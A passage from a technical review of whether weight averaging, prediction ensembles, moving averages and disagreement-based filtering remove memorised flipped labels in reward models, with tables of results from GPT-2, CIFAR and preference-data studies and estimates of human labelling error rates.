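Here $E_\theta(x)$ is the fine-tuned model's loss on article $x$, and $E_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's loss. The loss is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability, so a lower ratio means more memorisation, and a ratio of 1 means that fine-tuning did not change the loss. The reported values are consistent with a loss averaged over tokens, in which case a ratio of 0.22 means that the fine-tuned model typically gives each token about 4.5 times its original probability.

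The table gives the average ratios for single runs and for merges of up to four runs. The last column is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on articles not used to train any run.

| Runs merged | Articles in one run's data | Articles in every run's data | Perplexity on unseen articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 35.3 to 35.8 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 30.6 |
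| 4 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 30.2 |

Merging three runs raised the ratio for unshared articles from 0.22 to 0.66, but for shared articles only from 0.22 to 0.24.

Although 0.66 looks close to 1, the merged model had not forgotten most of what there was to forget. Fine-tuning made GPT-2 worse on text it hadn't seen, so an unseen article has a ratio above 1. Dividing the perplexities on unseen articles by the original model's 23.5 gives a baseline of about 1.5 for a single run and 1.3 for the merge of three. If $U$ is this baseline, the share of the memorisation that merging keeps is, on a logarithmic scale,

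$$\text{share kept} = \frac{\ln(U_{\text{merged}}/R_{\text{merged}})}{\ln(U_{\text{single}}/R_{\text{single}})} .$$

This comes to about 53% for unshared articles with two runs, 35% with three and 27% with four. For shared articles, the corresponding figures are 91%, 88% and 87%.

The figures for unshared articles are close to a half, a third and a quarter, as simple dilution would give. In the feature model, prediction ensembling dilutes a feature this way, while weight averaging squares the fraction and should leave only 25%, 11% and 6%. The figures don't show this extra suppression, though their match with dilution may be partly coincidence because they come from log-likelihoods rather than reward scores. The BERT shortcuts disappeared more completely, perhaps because a shortcut stops deciding the answer once it is weaker than the review's own wording.

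Zaman and colleagues didn't test a prediction ensemble, but their figures limit what it could have scored. An ensemble's loss on an article can't exceed the average of its three models' losses, so its ratio would have been at most about 0.79 on unshared articles and 0.22 on shared ones. The first limit is too loose to show whether the ensemble would have forgotten more or less than the merged model. The second implies that it would have memorised the shared articles slightly more than the merged model did, which agrees in direction with Ramé and colleagues' claim.

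### Every flipped pair is a shared example

Ramé and colleagues trained all their runs on the same preference pairs with the same flipped labels. This is equivalent to running the GPT-2 experiment with only shared articles. The GPT-2 result therefore predicts that memorised flips will survive weight averaging unless each run memorises them through different weights.

The size of the effect in reward models fits this prediction. Merging two GPT-2 runs removed about 10% of the memorisation of shared articles, and merging two reward models removed at most about 15% of the excess agreement with flipped labels. The two measures differ, so the comparison is rough.

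The GPT-2 runs also had less in common than the reward model runs, since two-thirds of each training set was not shared. The unshared articles could have led each run to store the shared ones differently, but merging still preserved nearly all of the memorisation.

If the objection is right, a developer could make the filter work better by giving each run different pairs. Each flipped pair would then be in only one run's data, and its influence should fade as the developer merges more runs. Zaman and colleagues suggest splitting data this way to protect personal information. But each run then trains on less data. When Zaman and colleagues divided a fixed number of articles among more runs, the merged model became worse at predicting unseen articles. A single GPT-2 trained on all the articles from the three sets reached a perplexity of 27.5 on unseen articles, better than the merged model's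 30.6.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) offers weaker evidence that different wrong labels affect a model's weights in similar ways. It fine-tunes a damaged model further on a separate set of corrupted examples, treats the resulting change in weights as the direction of the corruption, and moves the model the opposite way. This could work only if the two sets of corrupted examples change the weights in partly similar ways. However, both steps start from the same damaged model, so the method doesn't show that two separate runs would share a corruption direction. With random wrong labels, the extra fine-tuning produced a nearly random classifier, so the direction may reflect a general loss of ability more than memorization of particular labels.

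### Different weights for the same example

Ramé and colleagues could reply that weight averaging depends on what the runs' weights have in common, and that runs trained on the same data can end up with different weights. One run might fit a flipped pair by using an unusual phrase in the worse summary, and another by using the topic of the post. Both runs would agree with the flipped label, but they would rely on different features.

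Zaman and colleagues explain their own results in similar terms. They used Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output depends on each weight, to compare which weights two BERT copies relied on. An overlap of 1 would mean exactly the same weights. For ordinary sentiment, which both copies had learned, the overlap was 0.81 in one pair of copies and 0.77 in another. For their separate shortcuts, it was 0.69 and 0.68. The shortcuts overlapped less, as expected, but even unrelated ones depended on many of the same weights. Measuring this overlap for the flipped pairs in two reward models would test the reply directly.

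The GPT-2 experiment gives the reply some support when training lasts longer, because heavier memorisation seems somewhat more specific to each run. After five passes through the data, merging left the ratio for shared articles unchanged at 0.40. After 15 passes, merging raised it from 0.14 to 0.17, and after 20, from 0.10 to 0.13. By the measure above, the merged model kept about 92% of the shared memorisation after five passes and 83% after 20. But Ramé and colleagues trained their reward models for about eleven passes, and the merged GPT-2 model still kept 88% after ten.

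Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) provide more support in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*. They fine-tuned an image model on eight tasks and studied which training examples it memorised. For each task they trained 40 models, leaving out different examples each time, and compared confidence in an example's labelled class between models trained with and without that example. For the hardest examples, training on the example raised confidence by 0.21 after 256 steps and by 0.45 after 2,048, while for the easiest the effect never exceeded 0.01.

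Over the same period, the weight changes from different tasks increasingly conflicted. Merging then hurt performance most on hard examples, and the hardest 30% made up more than half of the examples the merged model forgot. Horoi and colleagues conclude that memorising hard examples changes the weights in idiosyncratic ways, and that merging destroys these changes. They also note that hard examples often have noisy labels.

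This result comes close to supporting the reply, but the merged models had learned different tasks, so their weight changes would have conflicted to some extent anyway. Hard examples also tend to be those that a model gets right by a narrow margin, so almost any disturbance would make the model get those wrong first. When Horoi and colleagues removed the hardest examples before training, the merged models became less accurate, so some of what the models had memorised was useful, and losing it would not always be an improvement.

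### Averaging along one run

Weight averaging can also combine successive snapshots of a single run. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, tested this on data with many wrong labels. After each update, or every few updates, the moving average takes a small step towards the current weights:

$$\bar\phi_{t+1} = \alpha\,\bar\phi_t + (1-\alpha)\,\phi_{t+1}.$$

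The closer $\alpha$ is to 1, the further back the average reaches. At the setting used for the main results, it covered very roughly the last 20 of 200 passes through the data. The average did not affect training, so the plain and averaged networks came from the same run.

The networks were trained on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators mislabelled about 40% of the images. The averaged network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images peaked at 65.2% about halfway through training. By the end, it had fallen to about the same level as the plain network, which finished at 55.5%.

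Morales-Brotons and colleagues also tracked the correctly and wrongly labelled training images separately. The averaged network reached 90% accuracy on the correctly labelled images after 99 passes through the training data, when it had fitted 28.8% of the wrong labels. The plain network took 142 passes to reach 90%, and by then it had fitted 68.2% of the wrong labels. By the end of training, both networks had fitted every wrong label.

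### Comparing at equal clean accuracy

A model can agree with few wrong labels just because it is still in the early training phase that Liu and colleagues described. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), small networks trained with 40% of labels corrupted had fitted at most 3% of the wrong labels after five passes through the data, but later memorised nearly all of them. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models learning addition.

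Comparing two models after the same number of passes through the training data can mislead, because one may be further along in fitting the data. Comparing them at the same accuracy on correctly labelled training examples avoids most of this problem, since a difference on the wrong labels then can't come from one model fitting everything less closely. The reward model experiment of Ramé and colleagues had no individual run matched to the merged model in this way.

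The figures also allow a rough check on whether the averaged network resisted wrong labels in particular. Suppose it had fitted a fraction $m$ of all training images outright, whatever their labels, and treated the rest like test images, of which it classified about 65% correctly. To reach 90% on the correctly labelled images, it would need

$$0.65 + 0.35\,m = 0.90, \qquad m \approx 0.71 .$$

It should then have fitted at least 71% of the wrong labels, but it fitted only 28.8%. Uniformly weaker fitting can't explain a gap this large.

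Since the two networks match in clean accuracy, the remaining difference between them is the learning rate, which fell steadily during training and was much higher after 99 passes than after 142. Morales-Brotons and colleagues also held the learning rate constant from the averaged network's best point onwards, and its test accuracy no longer declined with more training. They conclude that the low learning rate late in training causes the memorisation. On this account, the plain network can't settle on a good solution until its learning rate is low, and by then it is memorising wrong labels. Averaging removes the jitter in the weights earlier, while the learning rate is still high. This advantage doesn't require different runs to store wrong labels in different places.

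### Snapshots compared with separate runs

*Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, distinguishes averaging snapshots of one run, which smooths out training noise, from averaging the final models of runs with different random seeds, which can reduce the risk of overfitting.

When labels are noisy, averaging snapshots taken during training has an advantage over averaging finished runs, because the earlier snapshots have usually memorised less. *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) attributes the success of moving averages partly to these early weights, which were shaped mostly by correct labels. This advantage depends on the network fitting correct labels first, which doesn't always happen. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks learning arithmetic fitted the wrong labels first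 when every update used the whole dataset. Averaging the final weights of several runs includes no early weights, so if every run has memorised a flipped label, averaging can help only if they memorised it in different ways.

Snapshots of the same run soon stop differing in which labels they have memorised. Once a network has memorised a label, later snapshots mostly store it in the same weights, so averaging them preserves it. This would explain why the averaged network of Morales-Brotons and colleagues eventually fitted every wrong label.

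When Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained three plain networks on the noisy CIFAR-100N labels, any two disagreed on about 38% of test images, compared with about 19% for runs of a similar but smaller network trained on the correct labels. Some of what a network learns from wrong labels therefore seems to vary between runs, which favours the reply to the shared-example objection. However, these networks didn't start from common pre-trained weights as reward models do, and disagreement about new images doesn't show how the networks stored the training labels.

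Hess and colleagues also found that merging two stages of one continuous training run preserved more of both the shared and unshared patterns than merging two models trained in parallel. Results from moving averages therefore may not predict what merging separate reward models would discard.

### Experiments with both kinds of average

Morales-Brotons and colleagues didn't average the snapshots' predictions, which might have resisted the wrong labels just as well. In *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data*, Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018) compared the two methods on snapshots of image classifiers trained with few labels and no added wrong ones. They found that averaging weights was about as accurate as averaging predictions, or better.

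In *BUMP* (2026), Kiss, Muntag and colleagues combined image classifiers trained from different random starts, after reordering their hidden units to match. For networks 16 times the standard width, moving one network's weights a tenth of the way towards another's raised test accuracy by about 0.18 percentage points. An equal move in a random direction gave no gain, so the benefit depended on what the second network had learned. Mixing weights and then averaging predictions did better than averaging predictions alone, which suggests that the two methods remove partly different errors. These experiments had no label noise either.

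*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, Kumar R and Akhil P, 2026) tests unshared knowledge more directly. The researchers fine-tuned a small model that answers multiple-choice questions into four specialists, giving each extra training examples for a different skill, such as ignoring misleading instructions inserted into the text. They then measured how much of each specialist's improvement over an ordinary fine-tune remained after they combined all four.

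Averaging the weights kept 52% of the improvement, with a 95% interval of 38% to 64%. Six ways of combining predictions kept between 26% and 54%. Only taking the most confident model's answer matched weight averaging, and the other five kept less. In the feature model, by contrast, a skill that one run in four has learned keeps a quarter of its weight under prediction ensembling but only a sixteenth under weight averaging.

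Accuracy measures a feature's weight only indirectly, because a much weakened feature can still decide an answer when nothing strong opposes it. The specialists also shared most of their training data, so they may have partly learned some of each other's skills. Replacing one specialist with another trained from a different seed changed the amount kept by up to eight points. Khan and colleagues tested only one model, on synthetic questions without deliberately corrupted labels, but their result is a counterexample to the claim that weight averaging always discards more unshared knowledge than prediction ensembling.

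## Do averaged predictions keep the noise their members memorised?

Averaging the scores of finished runs does little to remove the effect of flipped pairs in the training data, because when all the runs have fitted a flipped label, their average fits it too. The runs' errors differ more on new responses, so averaging cancels some of them. Both results depend on how long the runs trained and whether they all saw the same pairs.

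### Flipped training pairs and new responses

The table gives an example with five runs trained on the same preference data. Each number is a run's score for the response that is actually better minus its score for the other, so a negative number means a wrong ranking.

| Pair | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped training pair | −1.0 | −0.6 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
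| New pair | 1.4 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

All five runs have fitted the flipped label, so their average fits it too, and adding more runs of the same kind wouldn't help. The new pair has no label to memorise, but two runs still rank it wrongly, perhaps because the responses resemble something they memorised. The other three runs outweigh them in the average.

*United We Stand* (Stern, Shwartz and Weinshall, 2023) illustrates this with points on a plane, one of which has a false label. Three classifiers each bend their boundary in a different way to fit the false label. A majority vote of the three has a boundary closer to the true one, because the vote is wrong only where at least two classifiers are wrong. But all three are wrong at the mislabelled point, so the vote is wrong there too.

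An ensemble can therefore keep most of the memorised labels, as in Ramé and colleagues' experiment, and still score new responses better than its members do, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment.

The excess measure of memorisation can rise even when an ensemble has memorised nothing that its members hadn't. Suppose averaging leaves agreement with flipped labels at 40% but raises validation accuracy from 75% to 78%. The excess then rises from 15 to 18 points, because the validation error subtracted from agreement falls from 25% to 22%.

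An ensemble of two, the size Ramé and colleagues used, is also a weak test of whether averaging removes memorised labels. If one run has memorised a flipped pair and the other hasn't, the average follows the run with the larger reward gap. Unless one side usually has the larger gap, the ensemble will agree with flipped labels about as often as its members do, even if the two runs have memorised completely different pairs. With three or more runs, those that haven't memorised a pair can outnumber those that have and shift the average towards the correct label.

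### Networks memorise wrong labels at different times

Whether averaged predictions keep memorised noise depends on how many runs have memorised the same pair by the time training stops. Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022), in *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, studied this in image classifiers trained from different random starts. In one experiment, they trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels replaced at random. The networks learned each correctly labelled image at about the same time, so at any given moment nearly all or nearly none of them predicted its label. They learned the wrongly labelled images later, and different networks learned the same image at different times.

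Suppose three networks memorise the same wrong label after 6, 10 and 16 passes through the data. Between passes 6 and 10, only one has memorised it, so a majority vote can still give the right answer. After pass 10 the vote gives the wrong label, and after pass 16 all three networks do. An experimenter who tested the ensemble at pass 8 would therefore conclude that averaging removes memorised noise, but would reach the opposite conclusion at pass 20.

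Shwartz and colleagues also proved that, under some assumptions, linear regression models trained by gradient descent from random starts agree less when overfitting increases in all of them at once. In their experiments with deep networks, agreement fell when test accuracy fell, but this pattern disappeared when the networks didn't overfit.

In the main experiment of Ramé and colleagues, the reward models agreed with slightly less than half of the flipped labels, so not every run had memorised all of them. A larger ensemble might therefore have removed some of the memorised labels. However, the runs started from the same pre-trained weights and output layer, so they may have memorised a given pair at more similar times than networks with different random starts would.

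### The gain on new inputs

Stern and colleagues measured how much averaging helps on new inputs. They trained five networks on each of several image and text datasets with wrong labels, then compared the average of their predicted probabilities at the end of training with the predictions of a single network. The table gives test accuracy. Random noise replaces a label with any other label, while patterned noise always replaces a given class with the same wrong one. The last column shows a method they developed that also uses predictions from earlier in training.

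| Task | Possible answers | Wrong labels | One network | Average of five | Votes pooled over training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 10 | 20% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10, random | 10 | 40% | 67.7% | 79.5% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, patterned | 10 | 40% | 59.7% | 63.3% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-100, random | 100 | 40% | 51.1% | 64.2% | 69.7% |
| MNLI (text) | 3 | 40% | 74.5% | 77.3% | 79.3% |
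| QQP (text) | 2 | 20% | 85.7% | 88.2% | 88.8% |
| QQP (text) | 2 | 40% | 75.6% | 77.0% | 82.2% |
| QNLI (text) | 2 | 20% | 86.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| QNLI (text) | 2 | 40% | 74.5% | 74.3% | 82.5% |

When image labels were wrong at random, averaging the predictions of five networks gained between 5 and 13 points on these tests. This is strong evidence that an ensemble does not simply pass on the harm that wrong labels do to its members. But the gain was only 3.6 points when 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong in a systematic way, and it was small or absent on the text tasks.

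QQP and QNLI, the two tasks with only two possible answers, are the closest to preference pairs. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, and in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. With 40% of labels wrong, averaging gained 1.4 points on QQP and nothing on QNLI.

One likely reason is that errors can't scatter when there is only one wrong answer. Suppose that two of five networks correctly call an image a cat, while the others call it a dog, a truck and a bird. "Cat" wins with two votes. On a preference pair, three networks that are wrong must all choose the same wrong order, so they win. The large gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 therefore probably overstate what averaging would do for reward models. (The text tasks also differ from the image tasks in other ways, so this may not be the whole explanation.)

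Even on images, the ensemble's accuracy fell during training as its members memorised wrong labels, though it stayed above theirs. On CIFAR-10 with 40% random noise, a majority vote of five networks reached 78.5%, and adding networks until accuracy stopped improving raised this to 84.2%.

Pooling votes over training did much better. Stern and colleagues saved each network's prediction after every pass through the data and chose the answer with the most votes across all networks and passes:

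$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_{c}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(v_{1,t}(c) + v_{2,t}(c) + \dots + v_{N,t}(c)\bigr).$$

Here $N$ is the number of networks, $T$ is the number of passes, and $v_{i,t}(c)$ is 1 if network $i$ chose answer $c$ after pass $t$ and 0 otherwise. An error gets few votes if it appears late in training and at different times in different networks. This method gained eight points on QNLI with 40% of labels wrong, where ordinary averaging gained nothing. Using only a few saved passes per network gave nearly the same accuracy as using all of them.

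The pooled method therefore ensembles early, less corrupted versions of the networks along with the final ones, much as a moving average of weights does. It isn't always better than the ordinary average. On Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs with naturally occurring errors in an estimated 8% of its labels, the pooled method reached 87.4% and the ordinary average 87.9%.

### Stopping early and giving members different data

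A rough calculation shows how the training of the members changes the result. Suppose each member sees a random share $s$ of the training pairs and fits a share $m$ of the flipped ones it sees, with chance deciding which ones. It treats all other pairs as unseen, and its accuracy on unseen pairs is $a$. The share of members that agree with a typical flipped label is then

$$sm + (1-sm)(1-a).$$

A large ensemble that votes will restore the true order of such a pair if this share is below one half, which means

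$$sm < \frac{a-\tfrac12}{a}.$$

With $a = 0.77$, the limit is about 0.35. The runs of Ramé and colleagues all saw the same data ($s = 1$) and fitted about 31% of the flipped pairs outright, just below the limit. Stopping earlier lowers $m$, and giving each run a different subset lowers $s$. If some flipped pairs are so easy to memorise that every run that sees them does, $m$ is effectively 1 for those pairs, and only smaller subsets can help.

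Bagging, an old way to make subsets, trains each member on a sample drawn from the data with replacement, which on average contains about 63% of the distinct examples. If every member memorises a flipped label whenever its sample includes it, a majority of members would still reproduce that label. If members fit only 31% of the flipped pairs they see, $sm$ falls to about 0.20, well below the limit.

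Unlike bagging, boosting trains members one after another and gives more weight to the examples that earlier members got wrong. These often include mislabelled examples, so boosting trains its later members more heavily on the noise. *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees* (Dietterich, 2000) reports that boosting was more accurate when the labels contained little or no noise, but bagging was much better when they contained a lot. Researchers therefore knew long before the work on reward models that the effect of label noise on an ensemble depends on how its members are trained.

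Nikolaidis, Plagemann and colleagues (2021), in *Using Under-trained Deep Ensembles to Learn Under Extreme Label Noise*, trained 100 networks, each on a random two-thirds of the data. They usually stopped training after four passes through the data, compared with 200 for their ordinary networks. Each network then labelled the third it hadn't trained on, which gave every example roughly 33 votes. Those votes became the example's new label, and a final network was trained on the new labels.

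This procedure evaluates each training example using only networks that were not trained on it. None of them can have memorised its label, which eliminates the problem of unanimous memorisation. The remaining errors are those the networks learned from other examples.

Their medical task was to decide from breathing sensors, yes or no, whether a sleeper had stopped breathing properly during a given minute. The table gives kappa scores for predictions from airflow at the nose, where 0 means chance agreement with the true labels and 1 means perfect agreement.

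| Flipped labels | Ordinary network | Network trained on the ensemble's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 35% | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 0.58 |

With correct labels, the ordinary network scored 0.92. The gains are far larger than those Stern and colleagues found for simple averaging on two-answer text tasks. But the comparison favours the ensemble, because the ordinary network trained long enough to memorise a great deal. With 45% of labels flipped, its kappa fell steeply early in training, so stopping it sooner would probably have closed part of the gap. Nikolaidis and colleagues show this fall only as a curve, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the ensemble and how much from early stopping.

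In a more realistic test, a non-expert labelled part of the data. For the oxygen sensor, 74.5% of these labels matched an expert's, and the method raised kappa from 0.59 to 0.74. Where 94% of the labels matched, it raised kappa only from 0.84 to 0.86. Nikolaidis and colleagues expect the method to fail when a labeller makes the same mistake consistently, because the networks would learn the mistake as a pattern even in a few passes.

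Stopping early has drawbacks too. Stern and colleagues point out that networks can keep learning useful features while overfitting, and their pooled votes often beat an ensemble stopped at its best point. That point is also hard to find when the validation labels contain errors. Nikolaidis and colleagues avoided using those labels by looking for the stage of training when the networks' votes were most concentrated on one answer.

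Methods that discourage memorisation in each member may partly duplicate the effect of averaging. Stern and colleagues tested the regularisation method of Liu and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, with 20% random noise. It raised the accuracy of a single network from 54.5% to 57.5%. An ensemble of regularised networks reached 61.6%, about the same as a majority vote of ordinary ones (62.0%). With 40% noise, however, the regularised ensemble was more accurate than the ordinary one (54.0% versus 50.3%).

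### Disagreement as a detector of wrong labels

Separate models can also help find wrong labels, which a developer can then remove or correct before retraining. Shwartz and colleagues scored each training example by the share of networks that predicted its given label, averaged over all passes through the data. Suppose three networks all learn a correct label after 20 of 100 passes. Its score is 0.80. If they memorise a wrong label after 25, 60 and 80 passes, its score is the average of 0.75, 0.40 and 0.20, which is 0.45. The first network alone would have given the wrong label a score of 0.75, close to the correct label's 0.80.

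Shwartz and colleagues then split the examples into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group and treated the low-scoring group as mislabelled. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that the method flags (1 is perfect).

| CIFAR-10 noise | 1 network | 2 networks | 4 networks | 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
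| Random, 10% | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Random, 20% | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Random, 40% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Patterned, 10% | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Patterned, 40% | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Extra networks helped most when wrong labels were rare or patterned. With 40% random noise, one network was enough. At this noise level, Shwartz and colleagues removed the flagged images and trained a new network, which reached 91.1% test accuracy, close to the 94.1% of a network trained only on correctly labelled images. Removing the same number of images at random gave 81.6%.

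The method worked less well on real labelling mistakes. In Clothing1M, a set of product photographs, an estimated 38% of labels are wrong, but the method detected only 17%. Accuracy after filtering was 70.8%, compared with about 69% for ordinary training.

*Robust Training with Ensemble Consensus* (Lee and Chung, 2019) instead filters examples during training, keeping only those with a low loss in every member of an ensemble. The method assumes the noise rate is known. On CIFAR-10 with 60% random noise, a single network that selected its own low-loss examples reached 74.0% accuracy, and five networks that had to agree on which examples to keep reached 79.6%. A single network whose current and earlier versions had to agree reached 80.4%, so the extra information doesn't have to come from separate runs.

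### Ten reward models against their own labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, applied a similar idea to preferences. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, changing only the order of the pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score and averaged the result across the models. A negative average means the ensemble contradicts the label.

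The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, even though all ten reward models had trained on them. An earlier version, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), reports that training lasted one pass. So an ensemble of lightly trained reward models can fail to reproduce the labels it was trained on, whether or not those labels are correct.

In one such pair, the prompt is a question about how to study efficiently for a test. The labeller preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of practical advice. The ten gaps averaged −5.86, with a standard deviation of 0.75, so the reward models agreed closely in scoring the advice higher, contrary to the label.

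To check the method, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs and sorted them by average gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 16.4% of pairs in the group with the lowest gaps, 54.4% in the group with gaps closest to zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest. The reward models hadn't trained on these pairs, so this doesn't directly show that the method works on training labels.

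In a second test, which did use the training pairs, Wang and colleagues trained new reward models on separate slices of the data. The models trained on the 20% of pairs with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set. Reversing the labels of those pairs made them about as useful as ordinary ones.

They then used the average gaps in two ways. The simpler was to reverse the labels with the lowest gaps and train a new reward model. The other was to replace each label with a probability, $\alpha = \sigma(\hat\mu)$, where $\hat\mu$ is the ensemble's average gap, and minimise

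$$-\alpha\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-\alpha)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr).$$

For the pair about studying, $\alpha$ is about 0.003, which almost completely reverses the label. For a pair whose average gap is near zero, $\alpha$ is about one half, so the new reward model learns to score the two responses about equally. The loss is lowest when $\Delta = \hat\mu$, so this in effect trains one reward model to imitate the average of ten. The developer gets a single model of ordinary size without averaging any weights.

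GPT-4 compared language models trained with these reward models against one trained in the ordinary way, using 100 prompts per test.

| Test | Reversed labels: win / tie / loss | Probabilities as labels: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 66 / 24 / 10 | 69 / 24 / 7 |
| Helpful dialogue | 20 / 60 / 20 | 24 / 60 / 16 |
| Summaries, familiar data | 53 / 5 / 42 | 64 / 8 / 28 |
| Summaries, unfamiliar data | 53 / 12 / 35 | 61 / 5 / 34 |

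Correcting labels clearly helped with harmful prompts and made no difference to helpfulness. For summaries, the gains from reversing labels alone were small enough that chance may explain part of them. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended questions scored out of 10, the score rose from 5.82 to 6.22 with reversed labels and to 6.32 with probabilities. An ordinary reward model's validation accuracy peaked after about 4,500 steps and then declined, while the accuracy of models trained on corrected labels held steady.

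### One model may be enough

Wang and colleagues identified wrong labels mainly through agreement among their reward models, rather than through the disagreement that an ensemble keeps and weight averaging loses. They used the average gap as the signal, and the pair about studying stood out because ten reward models together contradicted its label. The pairs whose gaps varied most across the models mainly had strong and probably correct preferences. A merged model also produces a gap for every pair, so it could in principle be used to identify wrong labels too.

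*RLTHF* (2025) reports a version of this with one reward model. It trained the model on all the human labels, then reversed the labels that the model contradicted, which were 25% of Anthropic's dialogue data and 20% of TL;DR. On both datasets, language models trained directly on the corrected preferences improved more than those trained on the originals. *RE-PO* (2025) also works without an ensemble. It estimates a confidence for each label during training and reduces the influence of doubtful ones. For example, one prompt in its data asked for only a category number, but the preferred response followed the right number with a lot of irrelevant text. The method gave that label a confidence of 0.037.

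A single reward model that filters its own training data can select pairs according to its own mistakes and then learn those mistakes more firmly. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having two reward models choose training data for each other. In each batch, each model selects the preference pairs on which its loss is lowest, and the other model trains only on those. With 40% of the labels in Anthropic's data flipped, this method scored 74.4% on RewardBench. A single model that chose its own pairs scored 67.6%, less than the 71.5% scored by a single model that trained on all the pairs in order of difficulty.

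A second model helps less in detecting flipped labels than these scores suggest. Zhang and colleagues took the 40% of pairs with the highest loss and counted how many had flipped labels. The share was 83% for their method and 78% for an ordinary reward model, compared with 40% for a random choice. Their method uses disagreement between two reward models to clean the data but keeps only one of them after training, so it needs no ensemble to score responses.

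Other recent work uses disagreement mainly to find unfamiliar responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) measures it as the standard deviation of scores from reward models trained with different data splits or random seeds, and takes a high value as a sign that a response is unlike the training data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) makes ensemble disagreement the objective of a game. One player constructs an alternative to a response, and the other learns to avoid responses on which the ensemble is easy to exploit. The paper also describes work that uses disagreement to choose which pairs people should label next.

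## Are real labelling errors random or shared?

Most of the reward model experiments with added noise flipped labels uniformly at random. Human errors may follow patterns that every run can learn, such as a preference for longer responses, and neither prediction ensembling nor weight averaging can be expected to remove these errors. Real preference data probably contain both random and shared errors, but current estimates of label noise don't show how much of each.

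### Estimates of the error rate

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Labelled by | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
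| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| Anthropic's dialogue data | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The two highest figures are probably too high. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 examples in Anthropic's data, exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, so they seem to have treated each response as a separate example that is either good or bad. A preference label records only which response is better. If a labeller chooses between two good answers, the rejected one may still look good to a classifier, and Cleanlab may flag it even though the labeller made no mistake. The other three datasets include ratings of individual responses, which avoids this problem.

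Other methods give different figures for Anthropic's data. Reward models' predictions differed from about 25% of the labels in experiments by Wang and colleagues and in *RLTHF*, and reversing those labels helped. More than half of these labels were therefore probably wrong, which puts the error rate above about 12% if every reversal counts equally.

Agreement between people is another guide. *Aligning to Illusions* cites a figure of about 63% for agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its labellers, and infers that 10% to 15% of the labels are noise. A simple calculation gives a higher number. If two people err independently, each at rate $e$, they agree with probability

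$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 ,$$

which equals 0.63 when $e$ is about 25%. The paper's own 50 participants, recruited online, agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, which would imply an error rate of about 33%.

Estimates for this one dataset therefore run from 10% to 39%. Ramé et al. and Coste et al. used a 25% flip rate, which is within that range, but the range is too wide to confirm it.

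Agreement between labellers also fails to reveal shared errors. Suppose that on 15% of pairs all labellers tend to prefer a longer but worse response, and that each labeller also departs from their usual choice at random 10% of the time. Two labellers will then agree on 82% of pairs. The formula gives an error rate of 10%, but 22% of the labels are actually wrong. Using a reward model to find wrong labels has the same weakness, because the model can learn the shared error and then score those wrong labels as correct.

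### Close calls

The Bradley-Terry model predicts that labelling errors are more common when two responses have similar true scores. If the scores differ by 2, a labeller picks the worse response 12% of the time, but if they differ by 0.2, the labeller does so 45% of the time.

Those errors are also the hardest to find. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, considered someone who knows the true gap $d$ between two responses and must decide from one label whether it has been flipped. If flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, even the best possible decision rule is wrong with probability

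$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}} .$$

This again gives 12% and 45% for gaps of 2 and 0.2. On a close pair, a single label provides almost no evidence about its own reliability.

There is less direct evidence about where human labellers err. Pan and colleagues state that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement, but they don't measure this. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) bases its training method on the assumption that the chance of a flip depends on the pair's content. It attributes flips mainly to outside causes such as distraction or deliberate tampering.

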